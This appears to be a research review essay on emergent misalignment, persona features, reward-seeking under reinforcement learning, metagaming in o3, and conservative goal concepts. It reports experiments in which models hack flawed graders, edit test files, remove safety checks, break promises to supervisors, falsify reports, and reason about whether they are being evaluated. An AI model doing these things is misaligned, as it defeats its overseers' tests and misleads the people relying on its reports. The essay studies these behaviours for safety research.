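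Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or understatement, so characters other than a villain are also involved. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it more factually wrong, whereas steering with a satire feature did make it more factually wrong. The obviously wrong training answers activated sarcasm features more, and models trained on them gave more absurd answers. Different training data therefore seem to strengthen different mixtures of characters. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like the original model steered with any single feature.

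In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for such traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished chatbot.

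Steering shows that these features can cause misaligned answers, but showing that fine-tuning works through them requires blocking them during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only the change of speaker. This gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains.

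Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing random directions during fine-tuning had no effect. These results are the best causal evidence for the view, although they come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. This shows that the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment depend on the same directions, but it gives developers no way to keep one without the other.

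### Reversing the effect

If bad data mainly change which character a model imitates, a small amount of good data should change it back. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single borderline answer. Their overview gives a rounder figure of 200 examples for full suppression. The same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

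The narrow behaviour was more durable. After this second round of training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not fully returned to their original level either. Later results from Dubiński and colleagues are another reason for caution, because they show that misalignment that disappears from ordinary questions can return when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

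OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), suggests that the good data restore features linked to helpful answers. Many of the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice had to do with answering questions or giving practical advice. Strengthening the one that had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. That feature is most active where the assistant's reply begins in a chat. The web documents that activate it most are explanatory and instructional, in a tone that OpenAI compares to ChatGPT's default.

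Weakening several of the best of these features did little to make the original model misaligned. The features seem to protect against misalignment, but their absence does not seem to cause it. Training on bad advice therefore appears both to strengthen harmful characters and weaken the helpful one.

### Weak results with human-written data

The results were much weaker when people had written the training answers. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ten such datasets, some benign and others containing vulnerable code, wrong answers to mathematics problems or questions that broke OpenAI's content policy. Several models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave incoherent ones. With the usual limit on incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The flawed datasets did only slightly and inconsistently more damage than the benign ones, and the toxic persona feature was not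 very active.

Both incoherence and misalignment fell when GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of the human text disrupted the model, and they consider this effect distinct from emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues' result with upvoted chemistry answers may have a similar explanation.

The persona view can accommodate these results, because most people who write buggy code or get a sum wrong are not malicious. By the same reasoning, ordinary mistakes in training data are less dangerous than deliberate sabotage. But deliberately wrong data can cause harm even when it makes up only part of the dataset. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active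 at 5% bad examples, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

### A default persona shared by every context

OpenAI's experiments explain why a behaviour might spread from one topic to another, but not why it sometimes appears only with a particular prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot has a *default persona*, the helpful assistant it imitates when it has no special instructions, which also influences its behaviour when a prompt gives it another role. Training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training in a more distant context changes only a local persona, so the behaviour stays in that context.

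To measure spread, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with one fixed system prompt and tested it with that prompt and many others. The narrowness of a behaviour is

Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the behaviour appears, and the average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. For example, a Qwen3-4B model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" to use the word "goblin" did so in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others, so Δ was 16.6 points. A low Δ indicates broad learning only if the model has clearly learned the behaviour.

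They did this for four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and reward hacking. With 15 system prompts and two models, this gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the default. They ran 10,000 pieces of web text through the original model after each prompt, averaged the activations at the last position, and calculated the angle between this average and the default prompt's average.

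Behaviours learned under more distant prompts were narrower. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounted for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. The strength of the correlation varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts.

They then used *activation patching* to locate the learned behaviour. While a fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either over the system prompt or over the markers that open the assistant's reply. If this weakened the behaviour, the replaced activations had been contributing to it. In the goblin and reward-hacking models, narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones depended more on the reply markers, which are the same in every context.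 OpenAI's assistant feature is also most active at these markers, which is some independent support for a shared default persona there.

### Moving a context closer to the default

A correlation between distance and narrowness could come from something else about the prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. In one experiment, they trained a model on one behaviour under the default prompt, then on a second behaviour under another prompt. The first stage made the second behaviour spread more widely. For example, when the first behaviour was mentioning goblins and the second was agreeing with users, the narrowness of the second fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Narrowness fell further when both stages taught the same behaviour, from 63.5 to 4.8 points for goblins, but this is weak evidence because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere.

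In the first stage of a cleaner experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond to 8,000 pieces of web text under a special prompt just as it would under the default prompt. This stage included no target behaviour. Narrowness then fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tested. Under a "playful mentor" prompt, for instance, narrowness for reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

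Their control shows how noisy these measurements are. It made one unrelated prompt resemble another, which should not have affected the playful mentor. The distance barely changed, but narrowness fell by 9 points for agreement with users and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. The fall of 18.5 points in the main experiment is well beyond this noise, but the smaller changes in some other comparisons are not.

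The theory accounts for the main results on both sides of the dispute about breadth. On this theory, fine-tuning on insecure code without assigning the model a special role changes the default persona, so misalignment appears everywhere. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixed data, ordinary helpful conversations keep the default persona stable, so the bad behaviour stays tied to the code template. This second explanation is an extrapolation, because Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts, not cues within a user's message.

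### Holding the default persona in place

Zhao and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, *persona-preserving regularisation*. While a model learns a task under one prompt, the method adds a penalty if its answers under the default prompt drift away from those of the original model:

total loss = task loss + average of D(original answers, new answers)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both sets of answers come from the default prompt.

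In supervised fine-tuning, the method confined behaviours to the prompts they were trained with but didn't remove them. When Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant" without the penalty, it hacked in 69.0% of cases with that prompt and 69.5% with others. With the penalty, it hacked in 74.2% of cases with that prompt and 10.7% with others. Training on a sample of the original model's default answers worked about as well. The method also made deliberate backdoors harder to notice, because the bad behaviour appeared less often without its trigger.

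The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function that ran without an error, even if the solution was wrong. They tested the results with four prompts, one of which prohibited hacking.

| Training | Reward hacking, range over four prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
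| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| Penalty for change under the training prompt | 0% | 40.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary penalty also stopped the hacking, so the new method's advantage is that it preserved about 4 percentage points more accuracy. But accuracy under a single prompt often varied by 2 to 6 points between runs.

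The hacking rate stayed near zero even under the training prompt, where the method imposed no penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has to produce a hack by chance before training can reward it, and that the penalty made this less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the examples supply the behaviour directly. The result shows that the method can prevent a behaviour from arising, but not that it can confine one that has already arisen.

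### Whether personas explain or only describe

A theory that lets researchers choose the character after seeing the result can fit almost any result. In the comments on the forum version of *the persona selection model*, one critic argues that it could equally have explained the absence of emergent misalignment. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so one might expect a model trained on such code to become a careless programmer with good intentions. A co-author replies that the training examples look deliberate. By his estimate, about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file when nobody asked for it. He adds that malice only has to become more probable than before, not the most probable explanation.

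The invented example with three characters illustrates the disagreement, because its prediction depends on numbers that nobody measured beforehand. If the careless character also gave bad answers 90% of the time, it would always remain ten times as probable as the malicious one. The critic concedes that the archaic bird names are harder to explain away, and asks for surprising predictions made in advance. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to providing these. Its models trained only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant still took on traits of characters it resembled.

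Other experiments fit the idea of a malicious character less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned one, though they often gave harmful answers too. When the model trained on bad security advice answered each question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 97% of questions.

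A malicious character might lie about itself, so this answer alone doesn't refute the persona view. But when the insecure-code model had to choose which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones only 14%. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment correspond to separate directions in the activations. The data seem to have changed some of the character's traits but not others. If a persona's traits can change separately, we can predict much less from it about new situations than we could from a coherent persona.

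Li and colleagues found similar gaps between datasets. In an Olmo model, the directions for misalignment learned from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the direction learned from insecure code made the medical model more misaligned. Harmfulness in the fine-tuned models faded with distance from the training data, but it did not fade in a model that was simply instructed to be evil. Fine-tuning therefore does something other than switch the whole model to an evil character.

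On the persona view, the intent behind the training data should also matter, but it does not always. In the original work on emergent misalignment, presenting the same insecure code as teaching material removed most of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found no such reduction in Qwen, where models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. The first training step favoured misalignment slightly more for the plain version, but this difference did not appear in the answers.

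*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. Its fine-tuned models gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character, and their answers varied more when a question was repeated. Losing this ability is different from taking on a particular character, though both could happen at once.

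Another doubt is whether Zhao and colleagues' results are specific to personas. Their persona vector is the average of a model's activations after a prompt, so it would reflect any difference between two prompts, including differences unrelated to character. Li and colleagues use a similar measure of distance to predict how far misalignment spreads, without referring to personas. The measurements may therefore show only that behaviour spreads to contexts the original model represents in a similar way, whether the similarity comes from persona, topic, format or something else.

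### Reinforcement learning beyond any human character

Even if personas explain what light fine-tuning does, they may explain less as developers do more reinforcement learning. The online essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a hypothetical model that has learned to predict three people: Larry, who is rude, Bob, who is careful, and Alice, who is clever and honest. Training on examples can move the model from Larry towards Alice, but reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward, including strategies that none of the three would use. As evidence, the essay cites the fact that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder to read and less faithful to how it reaches its answers, which would not happen if training only moved the model towards Alice.

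This evidence is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues think it unclear whether a model represents its written reasoning as something the Assistant says or as scratch work, which could become unreadable while the Assistant kept a human-like character. But they do expect more reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no characters to draw on. Still, Marks and colleagues did not find their theory a worse guide during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up reinforcement learning.

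Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* adds that some traits may be so useful for earning reward that a model acquires them regardless of the character it started with. If so, choosing a better persona would not prevent them.

Wang and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking provide similar evidence. One o3-mini model learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 standard questions, so it had not taken on a generally malicious persona. But it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and removed safety checks that blocked its task. These habits help to satisfy a weak grader. They could come from a dishonest persona, or be the start of reward-seeking that involves no persona.

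A model's behaviour alone may not show whether its deception comes from a lying persona or from the way it switches between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training teaches the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model deceives its users although neither character is lying. A commenter on the essay suggests training a detector on the model's activations when it plays a lying character, then checking whether the detector also picks up the switch to Bob. If it does not, tools built to find dishonest personas could miss this kind of deception.

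## The view that reinforcement learning favours strategies that pay everywhere

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, even if none of the characters a model can imitate would have behaved that way. Developers train a model in many *environments*, each a kind of task with its own scoring method. A strategy that earns reward in every environment is reinforced in all of them, while a skill that works in only one, such as knowing the quirks of a particular software library, is reinforced only there. On this view, more varied training selects for more general strategies.

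The general strategy that most worries researchers is *reward-seeking*, or choosing actions by working out what the training signal would reward. A reward-seeking model predicts what its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, is likely to check. This works for both essays and programs, and it still works when the task changes. But a model could instead learn a separate habit for each environment without representing its grader, so reward-seeking is not inevitable.

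### A race between two skills

The online essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking beats such local habits. In some attempts at a task the model reasons about reward, and in the others it does not. Its expected reward in an environment is

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

where *p* is the probability that it seeks reward, *S* is its average reward when it does (the reward-seeking skill), and *L* is its average reward when it does not (the local skill). All three lie between 0 and 1, and training moves the log-odds of each. Either skill can eventually reach 1, so the model never needs reward-seeking to get full marks. Each skill also improves faster the more often the model uses it.

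If training moves each log-odds in proportion to its effect on expected reward, the rates of change are

log-odds of *p*: *a* · *p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*)

log-odds of *S*: *b* · *p* · *S*(1 − *S*)

log-odds of *L*: *c* · (1 − *p*) · *L*(1 − *L*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* set how easily each quantity changes. The difference *S* − *L* is the skill gap. While it is positive, reward-seeking becomes more common, but very slowly if *p* is small, because a model that rarely seeks reward gives training little to strengthen. Meanwhile the local skill improves and closes the gap. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a large advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough.

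The essay then adds transfer between environments. A model that becomes more inclined to seek reward in one environment also becomes more inclined to do so in others, though usually by less. The two skills can transfer too.

For illustration, suppose that the model initially seeks reward in 1 attempt in 1,000, that *S* starts at 0.8 and *L* at 0.2, and that *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. The inclination to seek reward transfers fully between environments, but neither skill transfers. The local skill then needs about 13 units of training in each environment to reach 0.8. The table shows how common reward-seeking is by the time the local skill reaches that level.

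| Environments | Attempts that involve reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.16% |
| 200 | 0.46% |
| 250 | 4% |
| 300 | Almost 100% |

In the first four rows, the local skill catches up before reward-seeking takes over. With 300 environments, reward-seeking takes over first, and the local skill stops improving because the model no longer uses it. The change is sudden because each increase in *p* makes the next one larger.

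While *p* is small, each environment lowers 1/*p* by about 3.9 over the whole race. Starting from 1,000, it takes about 260 environments to bring 1/*p* down far enough for reward-seeking to take over. More generally, the critical number of environments is about

1/(3.9 *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the initial probability of reward-seeking. A model that starts at 1 in 100 needs about 26 environments, and one that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about 2,600. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, these points form a straight line.

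*Physics of RL* also reports a nearly straight boundary, which appeared again in simulations of up to 10,000 environments. These environments differed in their starting skills and learning speeds, and transfer was greater between similar ones. If the model is right, a low initial probability of reward-seeking offers only limited protection, because enough variety in the environments can overcome it. This assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

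### More variety for the same amount of training

In the table, adding environments also adds training, because each environment gets its full 13 units. Developers with a fixed training budget have to divide it among the environments instead. In the invented case, variety favours reward-seeking even when the budget is divided.

Suppose a model gets 2,000 units of training, split evenly among its environments. With 100 environments, each gets 20 units, which is enough for the local skill to catch up, and reward-seeking ends at about 0.15%. With 1,000 environments, each gets 2 units, so the local skill does not rise above about 0.26, the skill gap stays wide, and reward-seeking becomes dominant. Developers who add environments to stop a model from memorising local tricks could therefore encourage reward-seeking, even if the total amount of training stays the same.

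Testing such arguments on real models requires measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework that could supply them. The framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

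### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model behaves like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

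The researchers fine-tuned the models on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred for-loops, which take more code. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate. They taught the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test.

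The researchers had to make the grader's preference conflict with another party's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please the user.

If *R*₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users do not, and *R*₂ is the rate when these preferences are reversed, the measure is

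log-odds of *R*₁ − log-odds of *R*₂

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union laws. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each stage of o3, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the measure changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two.

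Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete its programming assignment only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
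|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late version was not always less honest than the early one. It broke fewer promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

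Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research rewarded them for passing tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

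These experiments show that reward-seeking increased during one run and that rewarding cheating increased it further. They don't show that variety was the cause, because none of them varied the number of environments. The increase during the run may also not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the increase. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

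### Reasoning about what lies outside the task

o3's written reasoning provides separate evidence. OpenAI examined the same run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), whose title borrows a word for using knowledge from outside a game to decide what to do within it. OpenAI uses the word for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario in front of the model. For example, o3 considered whether hidden tests would catch a workaround, and whether a task's scoring might depend on certain keywords.

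This reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training run included no alignment environments. Metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for the files used to grade it.

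OpenAI found no sign of the malicious persona that appears in emergent misalignment, which suggests that reinforcement learning can produce this habit in a different way. The habit did not always lead to worse behaviour. In a task where o3 could lie to a safety review board, its reasoning about oversight increased considerably, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Later training, which included work on alignment, had uneven effects. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released o3. In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had adopted better motives in that task or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

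Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to cheat in and those that are not, and its unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which is good evidence that thinking about the grader increases reward.

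### Why variety helped in CoinRun

In CoinRun, variety had the opposite effect. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. The original levels already varied in other ways, but "go right" earned the reward in every one of them and could fail only in the new levels.

Variety therefore weakens a proxy if some of the new situations give it less reward than the intended goal. If the proxy gets at least as much reward in all of them, variety can strengthen it. Reward-seeking is unusually hard to separate from reward, because a reward-seeking agent goes after the coin wherever the reward depends on it. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the training distribution may not work against reward-seeking. A model can lose reward by misjudging what its grader will reward, but further training may only teach it to predict graders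 better.

However, doing what the user intends is also rewarded in every environment with an accurate grader. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with local habits, so it does not show that reward-seeking would beat this equally general goal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes a similar point about arithmetic, which probably transfers widely too but is not reward-seeking. As with the simplicity argument, graders' mistakes would favour reward-seeking, but where graders are accurate, some other factor must determine which of the two goals the system learns.

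### How much depends on the starting point

One candidate is how common each strategy is before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied this with a toy model in which an AI system can fail a task, solve it faithfully or hack it. Faithful attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and hacks always succeed, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Each training step changes a strategy's score, which determines how often the system uses it, in proportion to

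probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the system starts by failing 65% of the time, solving tasks faithfully 30% of the time and hacking 5% of the time. Its average reward is 0.29. The change is about 0.15 for faithful solutions and 0.04 for hacks, so the faithful strategy grows faster even though it gets less reward. Now suppose failures have disappeared, leaving 95% faithful solutions and 5% hacks. The average reward is 0.81, slightly more than the reward for a faithful solution, so training starts to replace faithful solutions with hacks. In Geodesic's model, a good starting point delays hacking, but enough training always leads to it.

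The starting point matters more if two strategies earn exactly the same reward. The strategy that is more common at first then extends its lead throughout training. Geodesic applied this to an aligned and a misaligned motive that produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked identical during training, but only those in which the aligned motive was more common at the start generalised well. Chance also matters, because in real training the model learns from a limited sample of attempts, and a few early hacks can change how the run develops.

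Experiments on language models confirm that the starting point can affect what a model learns, though they have not yet shown this for goals like these. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 16 paired runs with two versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its early training. Both versions learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, but they learned different things. Because the attempts were fixed in advance, the starting model must affect more than which strategies it tries.

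### Separate habits for separate environments

A model might also learn different habits for different tasks and switch between them according to the task it recognises. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account in which training increases or reduces the influence of computations that particular contexts can activate. Reward-seeking could be one such computation, active in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Conditional policies show that fine-tuned models can separate behaviours by context in this way.

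Switching of this kind would undermine the argument from variety, which depends on practice in one environment strengthening reward-seeking in the others. If only half of each change carried over in the invented case, the 300 environments would have the effect of about 150, short of the 260 needed for reward-seeking to take over. At least 86% of each change would have to carry over to reach that threshold.

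Some of the evidence suggests that reward-seeking depends on context. OpenAI gave o3 a test in which it learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and a reversed version in which scoring below the threshold would block it. Over training, references to being evaluated became much more common only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a given kind of task, not as a fixed trait of the model.

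### Assumptions that may fail at scale

*Physics of RL* calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, although a model can mostly solve the problem and still think a little about the grader. It also adds up the effects of all environments, so the thousandth programming task can change the model as much as the first. If each additional similar task adds less, a thousand of them may have the effect of only a few environments.

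Another assumption is that improving the local skill does not improve the reward-seeking skill. In practice, a model that wants to please a programming grader still has to know how to program. The essay suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if this were taken into account, since it could draw on everything the model learns locally. A commenter objects that reasoning about the grader takes effort, and that a model that needs the local skill anyway might do better to spend that effort on improving it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the grader rewards something other than good work.

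The essay proposes settling such questions with small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap, the starting probability and the amount of transfer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses part of this design by varying how likely a model is to produce an exact string of text before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it easy to measure how success depends on that probability. To test how the variety of environments affects reward-seeking, researchers would also have to change the number of environments while keeping the total amount of training the same.

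## Whether learned goals should be made narrow or broad

The views described so far concern how broad a learner's goals become if nobody controls their breadth. Developers who could control it would still have to decide how broad to make the goals. A narrow goal accepts few outcomes, which leaves less room for harmful ones that its designers failed to foresee. But a system also has to behave well in situations that nobody listed in advance, which favours broader goals.

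### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argues for narrow goals in Arbital's article on conservative concepts. He considers an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its users, such as making a burrito. Its training examples may be ambiguous in ways its designers do not know about. If so, the system lacks the information to work out what the designers meant, and it is safest to make something very similar to the positive examples.

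Negative examples cannot replace this caution, because each poisoned burrito rules out only its own poison. Five ordinary burritos are free of all poisons, including ones nobody has thought of. A rule that stays close to them uses this information without anyone having to state it. The rule also has to be simple, because one that listed the five burritos' exact arrangements of molecules would not allow a sixth burrito.

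Unlike the size principle, Yudkowsky's proposal would build in a preference for narrow rules whatever the learner assumes about how its examples were chosen.

He also argues that the rule should be about burritos in the world, not images of them. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical to a camera, so even a very narrow rule about images would accept both. The system should therefore draw the boundary around whatever its model of the world says caused the images. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a small real case. Researchers trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, then trained it to get the block into a position it recognised as in the slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a place where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. Giving the robot its joint positions apparently solved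 the problem.

*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to methods. Asked to make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how burritos are usually made, rather than build one with nanomachines. If an unusual step had large advantages, the system could flag it for a user to check.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) mathematically defines an agent that considers many models of how the world might work and values each plan by the worst prediction among the plausible models. The agent hands a decision to a mentor when a sampled prediction of what the mentor would achieve exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero. The paper proves that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

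Yudkowsky does not present conservatism as a full solution. A system that had learned a conservative concept of smiling might give people heroin, because it would produce smiles only on real human heads and only with existing drugs. He considers this closer to the intended goal than filling space with microscopic smiley faces, but still far from safe.

### A penalty on false positives

Commenters on Arbital suggested that a conservative concept is just what a standard classifier learns when false positives are penalised heavily, perhaps 100 times as much as false negatives, and a further term favours simple rules. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so their description doesn't explain how a classifier would avoid them.

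The burrito example shows why the omission matters. The broad rule "looks like a burrito" makes no mistakes on the ten training objects, and 100 times zero is still zero. The term for simplicity then favours the broad rule. To make a difference, the penalty has to apply to everything a rule accepts, including objects that nobody has labelled. One way to do this is to choose the rule with the lowest value of

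complexity + *w* × share of possible objects accepted

where *w* sets how much narrowness counts. The table gives invented figures for three rules.

| Rule | Complexity | Share accepted | Total, *w* = 20 | Total, *w* = 1,000 | Total, *w* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a burrito | 10 | 40% | 18 | 410 | 40,010 |
| Usual ingredients, cooked in the usual way | 30 | 2% | 30.4 | 50 | 2,030 |
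| One of the five examples, atom for atom | 500 | Almost 0% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The learner picks the useful middle rule if *w* is between about 53 and 23,500. Below that range it picks the broad rule, and above that range it memorises the examples. The result also depends on how the designers decide to count possible objects. Poisoned burritos make up a tiny share of all objects, so an exception for one poison would hardly lower the total. The middle rule excludes poisons only because they are not usual ingredients.

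Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe how a learned concept can be too broad or too narrow. A system trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects might make extremely small screwdrivers if its concept is too simple, since these are cheap to produce. If its concept covers as few objects as possible, it may report that it can't make any screwdrivers, because it can't copy an example exactly. Training a second network to reject anything distinguishable from the examples could have the same effect, because the system might be unable to obtain the exact shade of paint and the second network would detect the difference. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether there is any natural category of concepts between the simplest and the smallest.

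### Strong search inside a narrow concept

A narrow concept can still include something dangerous. Even if only one in a million of the objects that fit it is harmful, a system that searches for the object that is easiest to produce will choose the harmful one if it is the easiest. Arbital acknowledges this problem and says that any safety measure based on conservatism would have to withstand such a search.

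Arbital suggests two defences. The system could refer unusual steps to its users, though they might fail to spot the danger. Or its definition of conservatism could exclude any object that is the only acceptable one with some special property it is searching for. But every object the system plans to make is special at least in having been planned by it, so this definition might exclude everything.

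Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that designers need to build in conservatism. Christiano (2016) separates two cases that the proposal might cover. In the first, designers hope that the system will extend the concept of a burrito to new objects as they intended, which he considers hopeless. In the second, a burrito is whatever a particular judge would accept after enough time to examine it, and the system only has to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdict. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system rewarded by the judge will learn and use it, because doing so earns reward.

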